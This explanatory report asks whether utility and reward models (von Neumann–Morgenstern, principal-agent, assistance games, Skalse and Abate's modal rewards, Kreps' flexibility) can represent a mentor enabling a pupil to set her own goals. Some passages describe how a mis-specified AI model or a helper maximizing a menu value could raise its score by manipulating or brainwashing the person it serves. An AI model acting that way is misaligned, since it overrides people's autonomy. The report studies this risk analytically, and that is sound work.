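# Can utility-based models of agents represent one agent enabling another to set its own goals?

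## What it means to enable someone to set their own goals, and the models in question

Utility-based models describe an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, with a utility function that gives each outcome a numerical score. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected score. Economists use these models to explain consumers, firms and employment contracts, and artificial intelligence researchers use similar models to specify what a machine should pursue. Nearly all of this work concerns agents acting on goals they already have.

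People also help one another at an earlier stage. A teacher, parent or friend can leave someone better able to form, revise and adopt goals without determining which goals those will be. This report uses "enabling relation" for this kind of help, "helper" for the person who gives it and "recipient" for the person who gets it. Whether utility-based models can represent the enabling relation is hard to settle, partly because "represent" has more than one meaning.

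### Five things a mentor can do

A mentor has a seventeen-year-old pupil who could become a doctor or a musician. She has the marks for medicine and a good ear for music, but she does not yet know what she wants. Here are five things he might do.

- He gives her tasks that serve his own ends. He conducts a choir, the accompanist is ill, and he asks her to play on Thursday.
- He serves a goal she already has. She wants to pass chemistry in June, so he drills her in chemistry.
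- He gives her more means for any goal: money, free afternoons, a second language.
- He chooses her goals for her. Having decided that she should be a doctor, he praises her biology, goes quiet about her playing and forgets to pass on the conservatoire's application form.
- He makes her better able to choose goals herself. He arranges a week on a hospital ward and a week with an orchestra, asks afterwards what bored her, and points out when she is repeating her father's opinions. Then he leaves the decision with her.

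Only the last of these is the enabling relation. A single act rarely shows which of the five a mentor is doing. A week on the ward could be an honest trial or the first step in a campaign for medicine. The difference lies in how he would respond if she drifted towards the cello. A campaigning mentor would change what he was doing, while an enabling mentor would do so only if he thought she was drifting for a bad reason. That exception matters because a mentor who loves medicine may find every reason for music a bad one.

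Having more means is also different from choosing better. A rich pupil with every afternoon free can have no idea what to do with her time, and another pupil can get much clearer about her aims without gaining any new options.

Enabling her also can't mean having no influence on what she wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences while acting, using tools, and even answering questions about what they prefer. After making a choice, people often value the option they took more and the one they turned down less, especially when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. The pupil's preferences are like this, so even just making her pick a summer course may change what she wants.

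### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a way things could turn out, such as the pupil playing in an orchestra at thirty. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Enrolling at a conservatoire is a lottery in this sense, since some graduates get orchestra jobs and some do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on a person's preferences among lotteries in 1944:

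- Completeness: of any two options, she finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when someone mixes the same chance of some third thing C into both.

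Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

where lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on.

Suppose a classmate has made up her mind and ranks playing in an orchestra above teaching music, and teaching music above medicine. We can set u(medicine) = 0 and u(orchestra) = 1. To place teaching on this scale, we find the gamble between orchestra and medicine that she considers exactly as good as a secure teaching job. If it gives her a three-quarters chance of the orchestra and otherwise medicine, then u(teaching) = ¾·1 + ¼·0 = 0.75. If she is then offered a course that leads to an orchestra with probability 0.6 and to medicine with probability 0.4, its expected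 utility is 0.6. This is less than 0.75, so she takes the teaching job. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 in place of 0, 0.75 and 1 would describe her equally well, because only the relative distances between scores matter.

In that construction, her preferences came first, and the numbers came from them. The pupil has much less to start from. She can't say whether the ward or the orchestra is better, so she seems to violate completeness. Some economists would disagree, because they take preferences to be only patterns in choice. She will have to choose something on enrolment day, so on their view her preferences are automatically complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. Many of them require only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without contradicting herself. The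 pupil could fill hers in at least two ways, and the theory gives her no reason to favour either.

An agent with a utility function need not be selfish. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility measures whatever motivates the agent, including moral commitments and concern for others, so a mother who accepts hardship for her children's sake maximizes utility like anyone else. Likewise, a mentor who cares only about his pupil's independence can have a utility function.

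### Policies and rewards

Many decisions come in a series. Computer scientists describe these with states (how things stand now), actions, and probabilities for which state follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "practise until nine, then study chemistry". Following it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that actually results. A reward function R scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward now counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and a step after that 0.81. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

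R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

So a reward function R defines an additive utility function over whole trajectories. Someone has to write R down or infer it before anyone can compute the best policy.

### Principal-agent models

In a principal-agent model, a principal wants something done and an agent does it. ("Agent" here has the narrower sense of someone acting for another.) Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture in economics, gives the standard version. The agent chooses an effort e, which costs her c(e). The result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck. The principal sees x but not e, so he offers a contract s(x) that makes her pay depend on the result. Her utility is u(s(x)) − c(e), and his is the remainder, x − s(x).

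The principal chooses the contract and effort level that maximize what he expects to have left after paying the agent, under two constraints. Given the contract, that effort must be at least as good for her as any other effort she could make, and the whole arrangement must be at least as good for her as what she could get elsewhere. Tying her pay to results gives her a reason to work, but it also exposes her to luck. Because she dislikes that risk, he has to pay her extra for bearing it.

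The mentor could be either the principal or the agent in this model. As principal, he might run a music school and employ the pupil to teach beginners. As agent, he might be hired by her family to get her into medical school, much as in Holmström's own examples of a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient. In both cases, u and c are in place before anyone signs, and Holmström assumes that the parties "know each other's utility functions", which lets the principal forecast what the agent will do. A contract changes what the agent does but not what the agent wants. The principal has no reason to care how the agent fares beyond getting the agent to accept the contract and work. If the agent were a pupil with no settled u, the principal could not write down the constraints.

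### Assistance games

An assistance game removes the conflict of interest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a model of a robot helping a person. Both receive rewards from the person's reward function, which contains a parameter θ representing what she wants. At the start of the game, θ is drawn at random from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. In the paper's example, a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning should fetch coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

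Their office-supplies game shows how the two cooperate. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts with every value of θ equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she works as if alone would infer that θ is somewhere above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1, but a robot that reads the mixed pair as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Signalling her preference this way reduces the value of her own items by 0.04 but raises her total by about three points.

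This is a good model of serving someone's goal when the goal is hard to communicate, but it applies only if that person knows θ. The pupil has nothing to signal, and a mentor who studied her choices for evidence of θ would be looking for something that may not exist yet.

Ten years of later work has loosened some of the assumptions but kept this one. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot building a block structure that could become either of two shapes. In one case, if the robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone and starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, it finishes the wrong shape whatever she does. Their alternative robot treats her moves as deliberate hints, which lets her communicate and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. This gives her more control over the result,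 and it comes close to giving someone more means for any goal. But "any goal" here means any goal on a list that the modeller wrote, and she already knows which one is hers.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets preferences change from round to round. This seems much closer to the pupil's situation, but "nature fixes preferences" for every round before play begins, so nothing the helper does can affect them. The paper measures success by comparing the reward the pair earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences. That comparison makes sense only if the sequence would have stayed the same under the other policies, whereas a mentor's choice of policy would change the pupil's later preferences. The paper also considers an opponent who picks each new preference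 in response to earlier rounds, and proves fundamental limits on learning to assist in that setting. An opponent trying to make assistance fail is a much harsher case than a pupil who learns from her mentor, so these limits don't show that mentoring is hopeless, but they do show that fixing the sequence in advance affects what can be proved.

### What the models take as given

Each of these models takes a utility or reward function as an input. The agents use it to choose actions, contracts and signals, but no agent chooses the function itself. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe this as the usual practice in rational choice theory, where preferences are "fixed and exogenously given", that is, supplied from outside. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the main methods for training AI systems to do what people want make a related assumption,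 that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a system on people's judgments of its outputs.

Economists have defended the practice as a division of labour. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman: "The economist has little to say about the formation of wants", which he left to psychologists. This division is reasonable for studying how a petrol tax changes driving, but less so when the helper is trying to influence how someone's wants form.

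A better defence is that the pupil may have had a stable utility function all along but lacks information about hospitals and orchestras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may lose the preference while caring about her teeth as much as before. In Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change, beliefs likewise change while the values placed on complete descriptions of the world stay fixed. Much of mentoring fits this model. If the pupil learns on the ward that she faints at the sight of blood, the mentor has given her information, and expected-utility theory can easily explain why information is valuable.

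Probably not every change in what a person values fits this description. The same encyclopedia entry mentions the pleasures people lose and gain as they grow up, and the refinement of taste, which is hard to describe as learning more facts about things one already valued. A pupil who comes back from the orchestra caring about a kind of music she had never noticed before may have learned something or may have changed, and the distinction may not be sharp.

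If the pupil's desires can change, she must also decide which desires to plan by. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which someone must order the evening's drinks in advance. While sober, she prefers one drink to none or two, but after one drink she often wants another. She can plan by the desires she has now or by those she will have later. The pupil faces the same problem in choosing a school if a year at the conservatoire would make her want to be a musician and a year of medicine would make her want to be a doctor. The expected-utility formula can be applied to any utility function she picks, but it doesn't determine which one she should use.

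Utility functions can still change over time. In Dietrich and List's model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her, and change when different properties come to motivate her. A modeller could easily let the mentor's actions alter the pupil's θ. But such a model would still need a way to distinguish a change the pupil made with the mentor's help from a change the mentor made to her.

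Researchers who need that distinction have asked for a better formalism. Albert and Hahnel want economists to study how preferences form because they think comparisons of welfare under different economic systems depend on it. Kanwal and Tran want models of how AI systems influence what people come to value, since recommendation feeds and chatbots already do this. Other researchers in AI safety have asked for a mathematics of agents that could express something like kindness, or for helpers that act only on informed consent.

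### Three senses of "represent"

A model can represent the mentor by fitting a utility function to his choices in one setting. He recommended the ward in March and the orchestra in April, and some utility function ranks those recommendations above the alternatives he had. Fitting is made easier by the modeller's freedom to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose a man takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No utility function defined on cake alone fits his choices, but one does fit if the outcomes also include whether he took the biggest slice on the plate.

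It is harder to state the mentor's aim so that it holds across settings. A function that gives points for a week on the ward and a week with the orchestra describes what he did for this pupil, but is useless for the next one, who is torn between carpentry and the navy. A statement of his aim would have to describe what he is trying to do for both of them, and for pupils whose eventual goals neither he nor the modeller has thought of. It should also rule out ways of scoring well without achieving that aim, such as talking a pupil into a goal so easy that she is bound to feel sure of it.

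Explaining the relation is a separate task, because the model has to include the process by which the pupil goes from having no settled aim to having one, along with the mentor's part in it. A model could state the mentor's aim perfectly and still leave that process entirely unexplained, just as "make the patient well" states a doctor's aim without describing any treatment.

The answer may well differ between the three. How much is missing also depends on what the model is for. An economist who only needs to predict which courses mentors recommend can stop at fitting. Someone who has to instruct a human or artificial helper needs at least a statement of the aim, and writing it may require some account of how people come to have goals.

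## Theorems on what a utility function can express

### Autonomy as one more thing to value

Utility functions can arguably represent one agent enabling another to set its own goals, because they can measure whatever motivates someone. If a mentor wants his pupil to choose her own career, his utility function can give that outcome a high score. This requires no new kind of model, just as representing a mentor's concern for honesty doesn't.

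The same argument comes up for AI assistants that learn what a person values. If she values her autonomy, a competent assistant will learn this and respect it, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see why anyone should impose it on her. One reply is that an assistant that learns her values slightly wrong could score well by changing what she wants. Changing people's wants usually involves fooling them, so a separate rule protecting her autonomy would prevent some of the damage. This is a good reason for caution in building assistants, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that a utility function could include autonomy.

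*Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences* develops the argument within moral theory, against the common belief that anyone who values autonomy must reject consequentialism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences). In its main example, a young man wants to leave a traditional religious community, and everyone else there wants him to stay. Someone who values autonomy can give full weight to each person's wishes about their own life and none to other people's wishes about it, then maximize as usual. His leaving is then the better outcome, however many people object. If a curse would kill the others when he left, their wish to live would count, because it concerns their own lives, and he might have to stay.

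On this way of valuing autonomy, pushing one man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five maximizes autonomy, because five people get the future they want and one doesn't. Many people will dislike this result, but the essay endorses it. By the same reasoning, a mentor who maximized autonomy would manipulate one pupil if that left five others freer. Refusing to manipulate anyone is a different aim from maximizing autonomy, and a modeller has to decide which aim the mentor has.

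A bigger gap here is that the young man already knows he wants to leave, so his autonomy consists in other people deferring to that preference. The pupil has no such preference yet, and a mentor who was rewarded for satisfying her preferences could talk her into one that is easy to satisfy. The argument therefore shows that a utility function can reward deference to someone's goals, but rewarding how she came to have those goals requires something more.

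### Putting the process into the outcome

One way to add it is to describe outcomes more fully. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that an outcome can include how someone made a choice as well as the result. "She becomes a doctor" then splits into at least two outcomes. In one, she tried both careers and decided for herself. In another, her mentor forgot to pass on the conservatoire's form. He can score the first at 1 and the second at 0.

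Philosophers use a similar technique, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls consequentializing, to turn other moral theories into forms of consequentialism. They rank outcomes so that "do whatever has the best outcome" gives the same verdicts as the original theory, or nearly the same. To represent an absolute ban on lying, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* has each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields only finite utilities. A mentor who wouldn't accept any risk of lying to his pupil, for any benefit, violates the theorem's continuity axiom, so no ordinary finite utility function can represent his preferences.

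A fairness example is harder for the technique to handle. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between Abigail getting it and Benjamin getting it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either of them. If the treat going to either child has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½·1 + ½·1 = 1, the same as handing it over. Changing the utility doesn't help, because the average of two equal numbers is that number. Her preference seems to violate independence, which implies that if two outcomes are equally good, replacing a half chance of one with a half chance of the other should make no difference to her.

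The usual reply is that the toss is part of the outcome. If "a child gets the treat after a fair toss" scores 1.2 and "a child gets the treat because Mother picked" scores 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2 and she maximizes expected utility by tossing. This also explains why she refuses a second toss. When the coin favours Abigail, Benjamin asks for another toss, arguing that his mother prefers tosses, and she tells him he has had his chance. On this account, a second toss would add no utility because a fair one has already happened.

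Real people care about fair chances too, although they may be less consistent than Machina's mother. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose equal chances in advance and then switch later. Bradley and Stefansson connect preferences for fairness to a long debate over whether unusual preferences lead people to make irrational sequences of choices. Machina's mother avoids such sequences only because she still cares about the toss after it is over.

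Including the process in the outcome creates a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the scores from preferences among all possible lotteries, so any outcome must be able to be a prize in any lottery. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, objects that this is impossible if an outcome's description includes the other options available. "She becomes a doctor when she could have been a musician" can't be the prize in a situation where she could never have been a musician. The lotteries that the theorem needs don't exist, so nobody can derive scores from the mentor's preferences among them. A modeller can still assign scores and calculate with them, but those scores come from the modeller's judgment about what the mentor is trying to do, which is what the model was supposed to capture.

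### Why fitting one pattern of choices is cheap

Finding a utility function that fits a mentor's choices is easy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how to construct one for any fixed policy that picks one action in each state. The function gives 0 points to the action the policy picks and −1 to every other action. The policy never loses points, so it is optimal.

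This method gives the mentor 0 points for recommending the ward in March and the orchestra in April, and −1 for anything else. It also works for the campaigning mentor who hides the application form, and for one who pays to move his pupil from the ward to the orchestra and back but gains nothing. If all of these people maximize a utility function in this sense, knowing that someone does so doesn't help us tell them apart.

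Policies that require randomness are an exception. Skalse and Abate point out that no reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal then so is always playing rock. Similarly, Machina describes a mother who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets a treat than give it to either child directly. Expected utility can't represent her preference unless the outcomes include whether she tossed the coin.

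For most of their results, Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, which requires a reward function to rank all policies in the right order. They do this because training rarely finds the best policy in complicated environments, so it matters how the reward function ranks imperfect policies. The stricter test also suits the mentor, because he will make mistakes, and a description of his aim that covers only flawless mentoring doesn't show which mistakes are worse.

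### Choices that no single ranking fits

The freedom to redescribe outcomes has limits, which Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, works out. He makes the consequentializer's job as easy as he can. An outcome is an entire possible world, and "good" can mean whatever the theory needs it to mean. A moral theory specifies which options are permissible for each agent facing each finite set of worlds. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permissible options are always the ones at the top. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

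- Agent neutrality: any two agents facing the same options may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong in some situation where both are available, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Rules that forbid people from doing wrong themselves, even to prevent more wrongdoing by others, violate agent neutrality. If a colleague will trick two pupils unless the mentor tricks one, a rule against tricking pupils yourself requires the mentor to trick no one. If the colleague were choosing between the same two worlds, the rule would require him to trick no one, so he would have to choose the world the mentor had to reject. No single ranking of worlds fits both requirements. This is a problem for a designer who wants to give many helpers one shared objective, but it hardly matters for modelling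 one mentor, because his own utility function can penalize his tricks more than anyone else's.

Some strict rules produce dilemmas, in which every option is forbidden. If a mentor must never influence what his pupil wants, he may have no permitted option, since silence influences her too. A utility function always ranks at least one of a finite set of options highest, so it can't represent a rule that forbids them all. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts their exclusion in favour of consequentialism, and here it does seem more sensible to fix the rule than to give up the utility function.

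Dominance is the condition that a reasonable mentor is most likely to break. Brown gives the example of a rule under which an option is acceptable if it is at least 80% as good as each alternative. Suppose the mentor applies this rule to courses, scored by how well they would prepare his pupil to decide. When the courses score 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 80-point course is unacceptable. If a 60-point course replaces the best one, the cut-off falls to 80 and the 80-point course becomes acceptable. The 100-point course was available both times, so the mentor violates dominance. The man who takes a medium slice of cake only when there is a large one violates it too.

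A utility function can represent the mentor's choices, like the cake-eater's, if each outcome includes the other options that were available. Brown replies that value relative to the available options is no longer a single ranking. Many rankings then fit the same choices equally well, because they differ only in comparisons that no choice tests. This is not a problem for a modeller who just wants some function that works, but it means that nobody can infer the mentor's aim from his choices.

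### An aim about what the pupil could do

The enabling mentor seems to care about what his pupil could do as well as what she does. Skalse and Abate study instructions about what an agent could do, which they call modal tasks. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning.

An ordinary reward function R(s, a) scores an action a in a state s. A modal reward function R◇(s, a, τ) also takes as input the transition function τ, which specifies the probability of reaching each state after each action. Since τ determines which states can be reached from which others, R◇ can depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as R◇ does under every τ.

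They prove in Theorem 3 that for any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same order. But no single ordinary reward does this for all transition functions unless the modal reward is vacuous. This second result follows immediately from the definition of "vacuous", so it is interesting only if some aim worth having is non-vacuous.

The mentor's aim is, at least if he wants both careers to stay open to his pupil. He can recommend course M, which leads to state x, or course N, which leads to state y. There are two ways the world might be:

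| | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to her after course M (state x) | medicine or music | medicine only |
| Open to her after course N (state y) | medicine only | medicine or music |

The mentor should recommend M in world 1 and N in world 2. Now let her choose medicine in the end, whichever course she takes. Course M then produces the same trajectory in both worlds: M, x, medicine. Course N produces N, y, medicine in both. Let G be any score on trajectories. To prefer M in world 1, the mentor needs

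G(M, x, medicine) > G(N, y, medicine)

and to prefer N in world 2 he needs

G(N, y, medicine) > G(M, x, medicine).

No G satisfies both. Within either world the problem is trivial, because the reward can give a point for M in world 1 or for N in world 2. But then someone has to work out the right answer for each world and write it into the reward by hand. Skalse and Abate make the same complaint about the start-state instruction, where the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible. The purpose of reinforcement learning is to specify a task for an environment that the designer doesn't fully know, and the mentor's next pupil is such an environment for the mentor.

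### How far the two-worlds example reaches

The example assumes that she will choose medicine regardless, but a mentor is rarely so sure. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to want medicine or music, and he scores 1 if she ends up in the career she wants. In world 1, his expected score is 1 for course M and ½ for course N, and in world 2 the values are reversed. He therefore chooses the right course in both worlds by maximizing an ordinary score on trajectories, provided that the states record what she wants. Keeping her options open raises his expected score because she may use them.

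So the example is a problem only for a mentor who would keep music open even if he were certain that she would never choose it. The theorem can't settle whether keeping it open would matter. Some people will think it wouldn't, while others will think that choosing medicine over music is better for her than ending up in medicine because it was her only option.

But the ordinary score works only because what she wants is fixed in advance and merely unknown. If the mentor can affect what she comes to want, he can recommend N in world 1, talk her into medicine and still score 1. The mentor who cares only about results can therefore use ordinary scores safely only if he can't influence her goals, but the enabling relation is about helping her when he can.

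An aim that does depend on τ escapes the theorem more directly. Skalse and Abate suggest a practical version in which the reward depends on how well the agent could do at each of several side tasks, which they call affordances. For the pupil, one side task could be reaching medicine and another reaching music. Let V_med(s) be 1 if medicine is reachable from state s and 0 if not, and define V_mus(s) in the same way. The mentor's score for bringing her to state s could then be

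min(V_med(s), V_mus(s)).

This gives 1 for x and 0 for y in world 1, and 0 for x and 1 for y in world 2, so one formula now gives the right course the higher value in both worlds. Skalse and Abate also outline how a machine could learn to pursue such rewards by estimating what it could achieve at each side task while it works on the main one. They left building and testing the method to later work.

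Expected-utility theory allows a score like this. An outcome can include facts about what was possible, and if outcomes are entire possible worlds, as they are for Brown, worlds 1 and 2 are already different outcomes. A modeller could also include the relevant facts in the states, for example by recording whether the pupil holds an offer from the conservatoire. So Theorem 3 limits only utility functions that depend solely on what happens. Wedgwood's objection about missing lotteries does apply to those that also take account of what was possible.

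Two difficulties remain. Skalse and Abate's model has one agent, but mentoring involves two. From the mentor's point of view, the pupil is part of the environment. If she is certain to choose medicine, his transition function τ leads from x to medicine in both worlds and no longer reflects the difference between them. To represent that difference, the modeller has to give the pupil her own actions and distinguish what she could do from what she will do.

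The other difficulty is what "could" means. Skalse and Abate measure it by what the best possible policy would achieve. By that standard, a career in music is open to a pupil who could get into the conservatoire by following a certain practice plan, even if she has never heard of the plan or seriously asked herself whether she wants the career. The standard counts the careers she could reach, which are only means. A utility function that takes τ as input can therefore express the aim of leaving her with more options, but the aim of leaving her better able to form goals needs a further measure that nobody has yet put into the formula.

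### Balancing her independence against other aims

A mentor usually wants other things too, such as good exam results. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 covers agents that use some rule to combine several reward functions into a ranking of policies. If any single reward function produces that ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. One ordinary reward function can therefore express a trade-off between several aims only if the trade-off gives each aim a fixed weight.

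Many natural rules don't work this way. The mentor might put his pupil's independence first and use exam results only to break ties. Or he might teach her as effectively as he can, as long as her independence stays above some minimum. Skalse and Abate prove that neither rule reduces to a single reward function, except in degenerate cases, such as a minimum so low that every policy meets it.

A third rule, making the worst-off aim as well off as possible, shows the source of the problem. Suppose practising only music brings her 10 units of expected progress in music and none in science, studying only science does the reverse, and dividing her time evenly brings 5 of each. A mentor who follows this rule ranks the even split first, because its lower number is 5 and the lower number for each other option is 0. But any weighted sum scores the split exactly halfway between the other two options,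 so it can't rank the split above both.

Tossing a coin once between all music and all science also gives an expected 5 of each, so this mentor prefers the toss to either of its results, like Machina's mother. That preference seems wrong for him, because the toss is certain to leave his pupil one-sided. He could instead maximize the expected value of the lesser of the two amounts of progress she actually makes. The toss then scores 0 and the split still scores 5. This is a utility function on trajectories, but it can't be written as a sum of rewards for single practice sessions unless the states include a record of earlier sessions.

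Attitudes to risk create a similar gap. In expected-utility theory, someone who prefers a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing has a utility function that flattens out as points increase. Skalse and Abate show that if the points are the discounted sum of one reward function, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, no other reward function has a discounted sum equal to that flattened utility on every conceivable trajectory. Reward functions are a narrow subset of utility functions, and several of the impossibility results apply only to that subset.

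Skalse and Abate report that Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task in 2021: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each of these, they showed that some tasks cannot be captured by any ordinary reward function. Three groups, the last being Bowling and colleagues in 2022, worked out which axioms must be added to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four for a person's preferences to fit a reward function. These results do not make the mentor's aims unachievable. Algorithms already exist that learn under strict priorities and minimum levels by keeping the aims separate.

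### Whether a helper has to maximize expected utility

Some writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable agent must behave as if it had a utility function. They cite theorems, often called coherence theorems, which they say show that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to be. If they are right, a competent mentor must maximize the expected value of something, and the only open question is which utility function it has.

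In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT reviews the theorems cited for this claim and finds that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The complete class theorem does concern policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which describe a series of trades that would leave someone who violates an axiom with a loss, but these depend on assumptions about how that person would trade.

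Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. EJT distinguishes two ways of having no preference between a pair of options. If a mentor is indifferent between his pupil becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, any small improvement to one option will make him prefer it, so he will prefer medicine if the medical place comes with a bursary. If he instead has what EJT calls a preferential gap, he will prefer medicine with a bursary to medicine without one, but he still won't prefer it to music.

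The mentor with the gap could be money-pumped if he accepted every swap for something he doesn't think worse. Suppose he holds an offer for her of medicine with a bursary. He swaps it for a place to study music, then swaps music for medicine without the bursary, and has given up the bursary for nothing. EJT's policy for avoiding this is never to choose an option he thinks worse than one he previously turned down. Having turned down medicine with a bursary, the mentor refuses medicine without one and keeps the place in music. If his strict preferences are transitive, and he knows which swaps are coming and can plan ahead, the policy never makes him act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness works on him.

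The mentor who violates continuity by refusing any risk of lying is in even less danger. He will pay the same small amount to avoid smaller and smaller risks, which may be excessive, but he gets something he wants each time. A money pump also does no harm unless someone offers the trades. Committees that decide by majority vote can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but this rarely bankrupts them.

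Wedgwood has a different reason for doubting that rational people must have complete preferences: the theorems require a ranking of infinitely many prospects, and human minds are finite. He discusses the weaker requirement that a person be able to fill the gaps consistently. A whole set of utility functions then describes the person, and a choice is rational if at least one function in the set puts it on top. (Wedgwood himself thinks that rational choices maximize the expected value of a certain kind of goodness, so he rejects utility without rejecting maximization.)

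Incomplete preferences, represented by a set of utility functions, suit the enabling mentor quite well. Some of his functions rank medicine higher and others rank music higher, but all of them rank a well-informed decision above a careless one. Unlike an indifferent mentor, he has no reason to start steering his pupil towards medicine when the hospital offers the school a small donation, but he has no reason not to steer her either. As long as she is equally well informed, pushing her into medicine ranks highest on some of his functions regardless of who decides, so it counts as rational.

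## Formal measures of how much choice a person has

To reward a mentor for what his pupil could do, a utility function needs a numerical measure of it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several such measures, though not to model mentoring. The economists mostly wanted to compare people's freedom or to value keeping options open, and the computer scientists wanted a sensible aim for machines that have no rewards.

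To test how much each measure has to do with forming goals, suppose the mentor can brainwash his pupil so that she is certain to want medicine, while the medical school and the conservatoire would both still take her. Her options are the same as before, and only the way she got her goal has changed. If her score on a measure stays the same, a mentor who maximizes it has no reason to avoid brainwashing her. If brainwashing can raise her score, he has a reason to do it.

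### Flexibility under uncertain tastes

Economists use the word "menu" for a set of options from which someone will later choose. The standard way to value a menu is by its best item, so a pupil who is sure to become a doctor loses nothing when the conservatoire closes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who rank menus differently. They find a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and they may like two menus combined better than either one alone. A person would rank menus this way if she didn't yet know what she would like when the time came to choose. The value of a menu A is then

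V(A) = p₁·(value of the best item in A under taste 1) + p₂·(value of the best item in A under taste 2) + …

where p₁ is the probability that she ends up with taste 1, and so on.

Suppose the pupil is equally likely to end up liking medicine or music. The career she likes is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 0.

| Menu | If she comes to like medicine | If she comes to like music | Expected value |
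| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Music only | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A mentor who adopts these values as his own would give up as much as 5 points to keep the second career open. So far he behaves like an enabling mentor.

Suppose he can brainwash her into liking medicine. The value of the medicine-only menu then rises from 5 to 10, because she is certain to like medicine, and the full menu stays at 10. He is therefore indifferent between leaving the choice open and settling it himself. If holding the conservatoire place requires a deposit worth 1 point, he gets 9 by leaving both careers open and 10 by brainwashing her and letting the place go. If brainwashing makes her like medicine with probability q, the medicine-only menu is worth 10q, so with the same deposit he prefers to brainwash her whenever q is above 0.9.

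Milder influence has a similar effect. If praising her work in biology raises the chance that she will like medicine to 80%, the medicine-only menu is worth 8 points, so keeping music open is worth only 2 points to him instead of 5.

This problem arises when the formula guides a helper who can choose her future tastes, not when it describes someone planning for herself, who can only prepare for them as she would for the weather. A modeller could remove the helper's incentive to brainwash her by requiring him to keep using the even odds she started with. But he would then also have to ignore whatever she learned about herself during a week with an orchestra. Even if she tried both careers and happily settled on music, he would still give up as many as 5 points to keep medicine open.

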